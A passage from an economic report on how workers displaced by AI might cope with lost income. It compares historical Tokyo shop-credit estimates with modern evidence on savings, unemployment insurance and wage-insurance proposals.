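- how closely its skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones;
- how many jobs there are per square mile in the places where its workers live;
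- the share of its workers who are 55 or older, which counts against it.

Occupations are ranked by the average of their four scores, which are put on a common scale and weighted equally. A rank of 14 means 86 percent of American workers are in occupations with more capacity to adapt.

Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations that rank in the upper half for capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of all workers, are in ten occupations that rank in the bottom quarter. More than four-fifths of these 6.1 million are in the first three rows of this table.

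| Occupation | Workers | Exposure score | Rank for capacity to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 2.5 million | 50 | 22 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 1.7 million | 59 | 14 |
| Medical secretaries and assistants | 831,000 | 62 | 23 |
| Insurance sales agents | 469,000 | 53 | 24 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 341,000 | 50 | 99 |
| Marketing managers | 385,000 | 60 | 100 |

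(The second row excludes legal, medical and executive secretaries. The exposure score is roughly the percentage of an occupation's tasks that a worker could do twice as fast with a language model. It dates from the time of GPT-4, so it probably understates what current models can do.)

An analyst and an office clerk have the same exposure score, but the analyst is far more likely to have savings and a good alternative job.

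The ranking measures both how easily people could find new work and how long they could pay their bills, and a worker can do well on one but badly on the other. Accountants, programmers and financial advisers have high liquid wealth but only middling ranks, because their skills are specialised or many of them are older. They could probably keep their spending steady for longer than you would expect from their rank, but then have more trouble getting back to their old pay. Workers in an occupation with many young people in big cities could have the opposite problem, with good job prospects but little or no savings.

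The wealth figure is also a median, so half the people in each occupation have less. For some occupations it comes from as few as 15 survey respondents. Manning and Aguirre stress that neither exposure nor capacity to adapt predicts who will lose a job. They also warn that rapid change could alter the ranking. If many clerks moved into child care, for example, pay and job prospects there might worsen too.

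The badly placed workers live all over the country. They make up between 2.4 and 6.9 percent of local employment across 927 towns and cities, and between 3.1 and 5.2 percent in nine-tenths of them. Their share is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Frankfort in Kentucky, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. Even in the town with the highest share, losing all these jobs would put about one worker in 14 out of work, whereas half of Blackburn was on relief or short time during the cotton famine.

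### Freelancers and first-time job seekers

American states fund unemployment insurance through taxes on employers' payrolls, which leaves out people who have no employer. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* counts 16.5 million self-employed people, including independent contractors, in 2025, and warns that official data may miss many. States also generally require about 12 months of earnings, so most first-time job seekers and some part-time workers don't qualify.

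Many households have little cash to make up for this. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey, 37 percent of adults said they could not cover a $400 expense with cash or its equivalent. That figure is for all adults, not only those without insurance, and some of the 37 percent could have paid by credit card and cleared the debt over time.

A freelancer's loss may at first look much like those in the Tokyo account books. If a translator wins three commissions in a month instead of four, savings or a card can cover the shortfall, provided the next month is better. But translators and interpreters have an exposure score of 82, one of the highest, and clients who switch to AI may not come back. A freelancer gets no dismissal notice to show that a run of bad months has become a permanent drop in income. A translator who waits for the old income to return may use up savings that would have paid for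 retraining.

During the pandemic in 2020, Congress temporarily extended unemployment benefits to self-employed and gig workers, and the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88 percent. Equitable Growth reports that the rate was 90 percent in California but 25 percent in Florida, and attributes Florida's low rate to the short time the state pays benefits. More than 20 percent of Florida's claimants used up their benefits that year, compared with 6 percent nationally. The federal government can therefore widen eligibility quickly, but the help people get still depends on their state.

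Young people who leave education and find no job have no severance and usually no benefits. They also lack the credit lines that workers open while they have a salary, so borrowing is a weak substitute for either. In 2024, 1.2 million Americans went from high school into the labour market, and another 1.2 million completed a bachelor's degree. Research that Equitable Growth cites finds that people who can't find work at this stage earn less and progress more slowly than those who start in better times.

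Most of these graduates would have to rely on their parents for housing or money. The family may even spend more, because it has another adult to feed. Parents can provide this support for years if they keep their jobs, but many of them also work in offices, so AI could threaten both generations' pay at once. Graduates whose parents can't help are probably the worst protected of all the Americans discussed here, because they haven't had a wage to save from.

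### Indian, Philippine and Kenyan cities

Ogasawara suggests that his Tokyo findings hold lessons for today's fast-growing cities, and there is a good case for this. About a fifth of urban households in India owe money to a shop, and about a quarter of Kenyan adults seem to borrow from shopkeepers. Shops in Rajasthan lend on much the same terms as Tokyo's did. Public help for people without work is limited in all three countries. The Mumbai experiment suggests that shop credit helps families avoid skipping meals. The Tokyo estimates are probably a fair guide for a family with one wage and no savings that loses a week's pay to illness.

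According to research on 14 Latin American countries that Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite, exposure to AI is higher among women, the young, the educated and people with formal jobs. If the same holds in Manila or Bengaluru, a typical exposed worker there has a salary, a bank account and quite possibly a bank loan. Loan instalments are due every month whether or not the salary arrives, and shop credit can't be used to pay them. Indebted call-centre workers might therefore cut their spending sharply even if they have money in the bank, as indebted Norwegians did.

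Shop credit also covers a smaller part of a better-off family's budget. In an invented example, a family that spends $100 a month, $60 of it at the grocer's, can put off 60 percent of its spending by running a tab. A call-centre worker's family that spends $500 a month, $150 of it at the grocer's, can put off only 30 percent this way, and half of its budget goes on a $150 loan instalment and $100 in rent.

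Formal workers may receive severance instead. In the Philippines, the labour code requires employers who dismiss staff because of labour-saving devices to pay them at least one month's wage for each year of service. A call-centre agent with five years' service would be due about as much as the average laid-off worker in São Paulo. If the employer pays it, the agent is more likely to spend early and cut back later, as the Brazilians did, than to behave like a Tokyo machinist.

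Shop credit matters more to people whose income depends on call-centre staff, such as those who sell them lunch, drive them home or clean their offices. AI cannot do most of this work, but these workers earn less when the staff lose their jobs. Their families are much more like the shops' usual customers, and the Tokyo findings fit them better, though only while few families on the same street lose income at once.

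### Informal work as a fallback

Displaced workers who cannot afford to wait for another office job may turn to informal work, which makes up about half of employment in much of Latin America and more than two-thirds in Bolivia, Peru and Honduras. Montes-Rojas and his co-authors built a model in which only formal firms use AI and the workers it replaces move into informal jobs.

The model cannot predict how much these workers would lose. It assumes that people move freely between the two sectors until an hour's work pays the same in both, and that the whole population is one household that pools its income. Nobody in the model is unemployed, and workers who have to change sectors end up no worse off than anyone else. A real bank clerk who had to start selling food would be worse off, and would have no severance pay or insurance if the food business also failed.

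However, the model does suggest why people who already work informally might lose income. If households spend a fixed share of an unchanged budget on informal goods and services, sellers' total takings stay the same. If the number of sellers then grows by 10 percent, their average takings fall by about 9 percent. Takings fall further if displaced workers also eat out less and take fewer taxis. A street vendor could therefore lose income even if AI can't do her work, and unlike a dismissed clerk, she would have no claim to compensation.

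A former clerk who now sells food has the kind of uneven income that shop credit suits. The Tokyo estimates might therefore describe fairly well how the family copes with good and bad weeks. But they would measure changes around the new, lower income, not the original loss of income.

### Saving before the loss

Unlike shop credit, savings don't depend on a shopkeeper's belief that the customer will soon be earning again, but poor households often have no safe place to keep them. Somville and Vandewalle (2023), in *Access to banking, savings and consumption smoothing in rural India*, tested whether a bank account helps. They took 204 households without an account in 17 villages in the state of Chhattisgarh and helped a random half to open one with a bank agent, typically about 300 metres from home. They then interviewed both groups weekly, for up to 17 weeks in 2014, about what they had earned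 and bought.

Households without an account spent 0.4 percent less on food and bought about 1 percent fewer calories in a week when their wages were 10 percent lower. Households with an account did not detectably cut back, because they had deposited money in better weeks. Average spending was the same in both groups, so the accounts changed only when people spent. Households without an account relied more on gifts and other transfers, giving less and receiving more in bad weeks, but this did not fully make up for their lower wages.

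Because the help was assigned at random, this is stronger evidence than the Tokyo account books that a way of smoothing works. But the villagers' losses were small and brief, and an account raised a household's liquid savings by only about 290 rupees, less than a third of an average week's income. That can cover a bad week but not a month without a wage. Smoothing also gets harder over longer periods. Somville and Vandewalle cite a study in Bangladesh that used yearly data and found an elasticity of 0.165, about four times theirs.

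An office worker with a steady salary can save far more, enough to cover a period without work. Someone who earns $48,000 and saves 7 percent of it for five years will have more than four months' pay. A lasting pay cut is much harder to prepare for. Replacing $12,000 a year for 20 years takes savings of about $150,000 earning 5 percent interest, and the same worker would have to save more than half their salary for five years to reach that amount. Most people can realistically prepare for a loss of that size only by spending less before and after it.

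It is unclear whether fear of AI is already making people save more. Workers more exposed to AI have more wealth, but their higher pay could explain that, and Manning and Aguirre's wealth data only cover 2022 to 2024. A convincing test would compare the savings of people with similar jobs and pay who disagree about how likely AI is to replace them.

Theory also leaves it unclear whether automation would raise or lower household wealth. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households that save partly to protect themselves against losing skilled work. In the main scenario, automation makes that loss more likely, which gives households a reason to save more. They still end up with less wealth than they would have without automation, because it also cuts low-skilled workers' pay and makes existing equipment obsolete. Bayraktar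 chose these assumptions as a stress test. With larger productivity gains and wider ownership of the profits, wealth rises instead.

### Proposals for transition insurance

Unemployment insurance was meant for temporary job losses and, as Equitable Growth points out, not for lasting changes in which jobs exist. Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) sets out a design and costs for a programme to protect workers from disruption by AI.

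Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016) describes a proposal to insure workers against lasting pay cuts. A displaced worker who takes a lower-paid job would receive half of the difference in pay, up to $200 a week. A bookkeeper whose pay fell from $48,000 to $36,000 would get $6,000 a year, so their income would fall by 12.5 percent instead of 25 percent while the payments lasted. Paying this to a million such workers would cost $6 billion a year. The payments start only with a new job, so the bookkeeper would still need savings or unemployment benefits until then.

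Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, wants unions to run a new system of jobless benefits and retraining, partly so that more workers come into contact with unions. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine support for laid-off workers alongside the federal debt, under scenarios with different combinations of job displacement, faster growth and greater inequality.

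Wage insurance doesn't help graduates who have never earned a wage. Equitable Growth describes a jobseeker's allowance that would cover them, with a modest weekly payment to people who are looking for work but don't qualify for unemployment insurance, including the self-employed and those entering the labour market.

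## What would the Tokyo estimates predict for a displaced worker, and how far off would they be?

The Tokyo estimates predict that a household that loses 30 percent of its income will cut its spending by 12 to 18 percent. That is about right for recent job losses in the United States and Denmark, but too low for a permanent loss, which probably leads to a cut of 20 to 30 percent. The findings on shop credit apply much less well, because shops would have to lend a family with no wage more each month than it used to spend on food and fuel. These calculations are illustrations, since they apply a rule estimated from fortnightly changes in income to losses that last for months or years.

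### From an elasticity to a cut in spending

The Tokyo regression uses logarithms, so when income falls to a share s of its old level, spending falls to s^γ of its old level, where γ is the elasticity. If a displaced worker has 70 percent of the old income left, the half-monthly elasticity of 0.358 predicts that spending falls to 0.7^0.358 = 0.88 of its old level, a cut of 12 percent. The monthly elasticity of 0.433 predicts a cut of 14 percent, and the elasticity for illness, 0.543, predicts 18 percent.

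The result depends even more on how much income a household loses. In California, according to Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, benefits replace up to half of a worker's earnings, but no more than $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks. Ignoring taxes, the Tokyo elasticities then predict these cuts:

| Household after a layoff | Income lost | Cut at 0.358 | Cut at 0.433 | Cut at 0.543 |
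|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two earners on $48,000 each, one on benefits | 26% | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| The 30 percent example | 30% | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| One earner on $48,000, on benefits | 51% | 23% | 27% | 32% |
| One earner on $100,000, on benefits | 77% | 41% | 47% | 55% |
| One earner, benefits used up | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row cannot be right, because a family with no income still eats. Ogasawara had to exclude half-months without income from this regression, so his elasticities cannot describe a household that has lost all its income. They are more plausible for a loss of 30 percent. The household heads' half-monthly earnings averaged 29 yen, with a standard deviation of 18 yen. Part of that spread comes from bonuses and differences between men, but swings of 30 percent were probably common. The Tokyo families had experienced losses that large, but only temporary ones.

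### Predictions and what households did

Some of the studies of job loss and lasting pay cuts report how far both income and spending fell, so they can be used to check the Tokyo elasticities.

| Households | Income lost | Tokyo prediction | Actual or estimated cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans on unemployment benefits | 17% | 7–10% | 6% |
| Americans whose benefits had ended | 46% | 20–28% | About 20% |
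| Danes, over two years after a job loss | About 10% | 4–6% | 4–5% |
| Americans with a permanent loss | 30% | 12–18% | 20% |
| Swedes with a permanent loss | 30% | 12–18% | Nearly 30% |

The first three rows match surprisingly well, although the American spending figures leave out durable goods. The last two rows take estimates of how households react to permanent shocks and apply them to a 30 percent loss. Compared with these, the Tokyo elasticities underpredict the reaction by 2 to 18 percentage points. The error is probably closer to 18, because the Swedish estimate is the more reliable of the two.

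Any correction for duration would be uncertain, because it would extrapolate from only two Tokyo estimates, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The elasticity rose by a factor of 1.21 when the period doubled from half a month to a month. If it rose by the same factor with every further doubling, it would reach 0.86 over a year, and the predicted cut would be 26 percent. The American and Danish households cut their spending by much less than an elasticity of 0.86 implies, because many had savings or a working partner.

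### The same total, paid for in different ways

Multiplying the Tokyo elasticity by the ratio of spending to income gives the spending cut per yen of income lost, which can be compared with the Danish estimate. The average Tokyo family spent 34.5 yen of its 37.6 yen of income in a half-month, and 69.3 of 76.8 yen in a month. For a small loss, this gives a cut of 0.358 × 34.5/37.6 = 0.33 yen per yen lost over a half-month, and 0.39 yen over a month. For a 30 percent loss, the figures are 0.37 and 0.43, because under the logarithmic formula each further yen lost reduces spending by more. Andersen and colleagues found 0.30 in Denmark.

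The match is less close than it appears, partly because the Danish figure has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. The figure rises to 40 percent among people who used no other bank, and falls to 26 percent when the sample is weighted to resemble all Danes who lost jobs. It also leaves out the part of the loss that public benefits covered.

More importantly, the two groups of households avoided larger cuts in different ways. The table gives the share of the loss that each source covered. Figures in italics are not distinguishable from zero.

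| Source | Tokyo, all changes in pay | Tokyo, illness | Denmark, job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop credit | 13% | 55% | Not measured |
| Savings | 4% | *17%* | 49% |
| Loans or lower debt payments | *2%* | *5%* | *5%* |
| Gifts, transfers and other income | 5% | *8%* | *10%* |
| Other family members' earnings | *0%* | *0%* | 7% |
| Lower spending | 33% | 50% | 30% |

The first Tokyo column adds up to much less than 100 percent and the second to much more. One reason is that the spending figures are per yen of total income, while the other figures are per yen of the household head's earnings. Unpaid shop bills may also be counted twice.

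Danish households kept up their spending mainly with savings, so their low figure is not evidence that shop credit works. Households that cover two-thirds of a loss from other sources cut their spending by the remaining third, whichever sources they use. An elasticity therefore cannot be used to predict what would happen if one source disappeared. If Tokyo's shops had refused all credit and nothing had replaced it, households would have cut their half-monthly spending by about 46 sen per yen lost, instead of 33.

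In the Danish data, savings covered 65 percent of the loss for households with ample liquid assets and 31 percent for the others. Spending cuts made up nearly all of that 34-point gap, covering 11 percent of the loss for the first group and 41 percent for the second. Both gaps have wide margins of error, but they suggest that households that lose their main cushion mostly make up for it by spending less, and that a national average can be a poor guide to either group.

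Family structure changes the prediction too. Danes living alone lost 3.6 months of household income and covered 36 percent of it by spending less. Those with partners lost only 1.5 months and covered 22 percent that way. The Tokyo sample includes nobody living alone, so its elasticities probably understate how much single people would cut their spending.

### Could shops replace a lost wage?

The average illness in Tokyo cost about 14 yen, less than a quarter of the household head's monthly pay of 59 yen. Shops covered 55 percent of that cost, according to the illness estimate. If the head lost a whole month's pay, shops would have to lend 0.546 × 59.2 = 32 yen to cover the same share, and they would have to do so every month the head was out of work.

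The average family recorded spending 21.5 yen a month on food and 2.3 yen on utilities, which include fuel. A family that bought all of this on credit and repaid nothing would add about 24 yen a month to its debt. So the shops could not have covered 55 percent of a lost wage, however willing they were to lend.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the accounts record all the food and fuel the family bought. If the 16 yen of monthly spending outside the listed categories all went to paying shop bills, the limit would be 40 yen. Shops could then lend 32 yen, but the family would have to buy four-fifths of its food and fuel on credit. The second assumption is that the illness estimate is the right one to use. With the estimate of 12.8 sen per yen from all changes in pay, shops would lend only 7.60 yen a month, which is easily possible but replaces about an eighth of the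 wage. With the monthly estimate of 1.1 sen, they would lend less than one yen.

How long shopkeepers will wait matters at least as much. Suppose they let a family run up m months of purchases and then stop. The most that credit can cover in a job loss lasting t months is

share of lost wages covered = (m × G)/(t × W),

where G is monthly spending on food and fuel, W is the monthly wage, and m cannot be larger than t. With G at 24 yen and W at 59 yen, the limits are:

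| Time without a wage | Shops wait one month | Shops wait three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40% | 40% |
| 3 months | 13% | 40% |
| 6 months | 7% | 20% |
| 12 months | 3% | 10% |

The first column matches Tokyo's usual credit terms, and the second may match those of Detroit's grocers before the Depression. The figures are generous because they assume the family buys as much as before and puts everything it can on the tab. For a call-centre worker's family that spends 30 percent of its pay at the grocer's, the six-month limit with a one-month wait falls to 5 percent.

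The family also has to repay the debt. If it managed to borrow 32 yen a month for six months, it would owe 194 yen, more than three months of its old pay. If the worker then found a job paying 20 percent less, he would earn 47 yen a month. At 5 yen a month, he would need over three years to repay the debt.

### A lasting pay cut compared with an illness

A worker who keeps a job at 20 percent less pay is still paid every month, but the losses add up. On Tokyo wages, the worker would lose 11.8 yen a month, or about 1,420 yen over ten years. That equals the loss from 103 illnesses of average length, or almost one a month. Discounting later losses at 5 percent a year lowers the figure to about 80 illnesses. Without discounting, it is 52 for a 10 percent cut over ten years and 207 for a 20 percent cut over 20 years. Six months without any wage would add the equivalent of 26 illnesses, or 13 if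 benefits replaced half of the pay.

The exact size of the shop credit estimate hardly matters next to these totals. Shop credit lets a family spend this week instead of after the next payday, but it doesn't raise what the family can afford over ten years. A shop could lend 24 yen once, which is less than 2 percent of the undiscounted loss, and the family would have to repay it.

Unlike influenza, a lasting loss may also be one that people see coming. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent, and those who used AI at work put it at 25 percent. But layoffs in exposed occupations had not measurably increased.

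Such fears could distort any estimate that compares spending just before and just after a layoff. Suppose a worker expects a 20 percent chance of permanently losing 30 percent of household income, and so cuts spending by 6 percent in advance. If the layoff comes and spending falls to 70 percent of its original level, the measured drop is 26 percent, from 94 to 70. The estimated elasticity would be 0.83, even though spending has fallen by the full 30 percent in total.

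Some evidence suggests that people are not preparing in this way. In the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), fears of losing a job to AI rose sharply between December 2024 and December 2025, and more workers expected to save less in the following year. Rising living costs may be part of the reason. The survey measured expected rather than actual saving, but if workers do save less, more households will face a layoff with little in the bank.

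### Data that could replace these calculations

A proper test would need to record when and why someone lost income, how much the household then spent, and where the money came from. Existing American sources each cover part of this. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) counts new unemployment benefit claims by how exposed the person's old occupation was to AI. In the October 2026 data, highly exposed occupations accounted for about 49,800 claims a month, slightly fewer than the month before. Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge, but they found clear spikes in claims from exposed workers after large layoffs that were plausibly linked to AI. Those layoffs could give researchers dates for a test. But the tracker has no data on spending, and it misses the self-employed and others who don't claim.

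The PSID, a long-running American household survey, has the opposite strengths. According to *HouseholdBench* (2026), it records a family's food spending and whether a job loss was due to a layoff, a firing, a plant closure or the employer moving away. Researchers could add AI exposure by occupation, but yearly spending figures would blur the sudden drop when benefits run out.

The Danish study is the best model for new research, but repeating it with AI exposure added would take a larger sample, drawn from several banks or a longer period. If a quarter of the 10,002 Danes had worked in highly exposed occupations, the standard error for that group would be about 13 points, and only a gap of about 30 points or more between exposed and other workers would be distinguishable from chance. Researchers should also include couples who work for the same employer, whom Andersen and colleagues left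 out, because a call-centre closure could cost such a couple both wages.

Bank records would still not show what a family owes its grocer. Ehrlich and Nigam have over four million dated entries from the shopkeepers' app in Rajasthan, including phone numbers that could help researchers find and interview customers. But shopkeepers had marked only about 1,000 defaults. Paper ledgers would be harder to use, since only about half of some 200 Indian shop owners kept any written records, according to the Wheeler Institute. Scanners in the shops, as in the Mumbai experiment, would remove the need for written records.

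The same method could work near a large call centre in Manila or Bengaluru, provided researchers started recording tabs before any layoffs. They would ask customers where they worked, then compare the tabs of those who lost their jobs with other customers' tabs at the same shop each week. The sample need not be huge. The Tokyo illness estimate, from five households, has a standard error of 20 sen per yen, and about 80 households would reduce it to 5 sen if they were equally informative. Tabs that stopped growing after a month would support the credit limits in the first column, and tabs that grew for three months would support those in the second.
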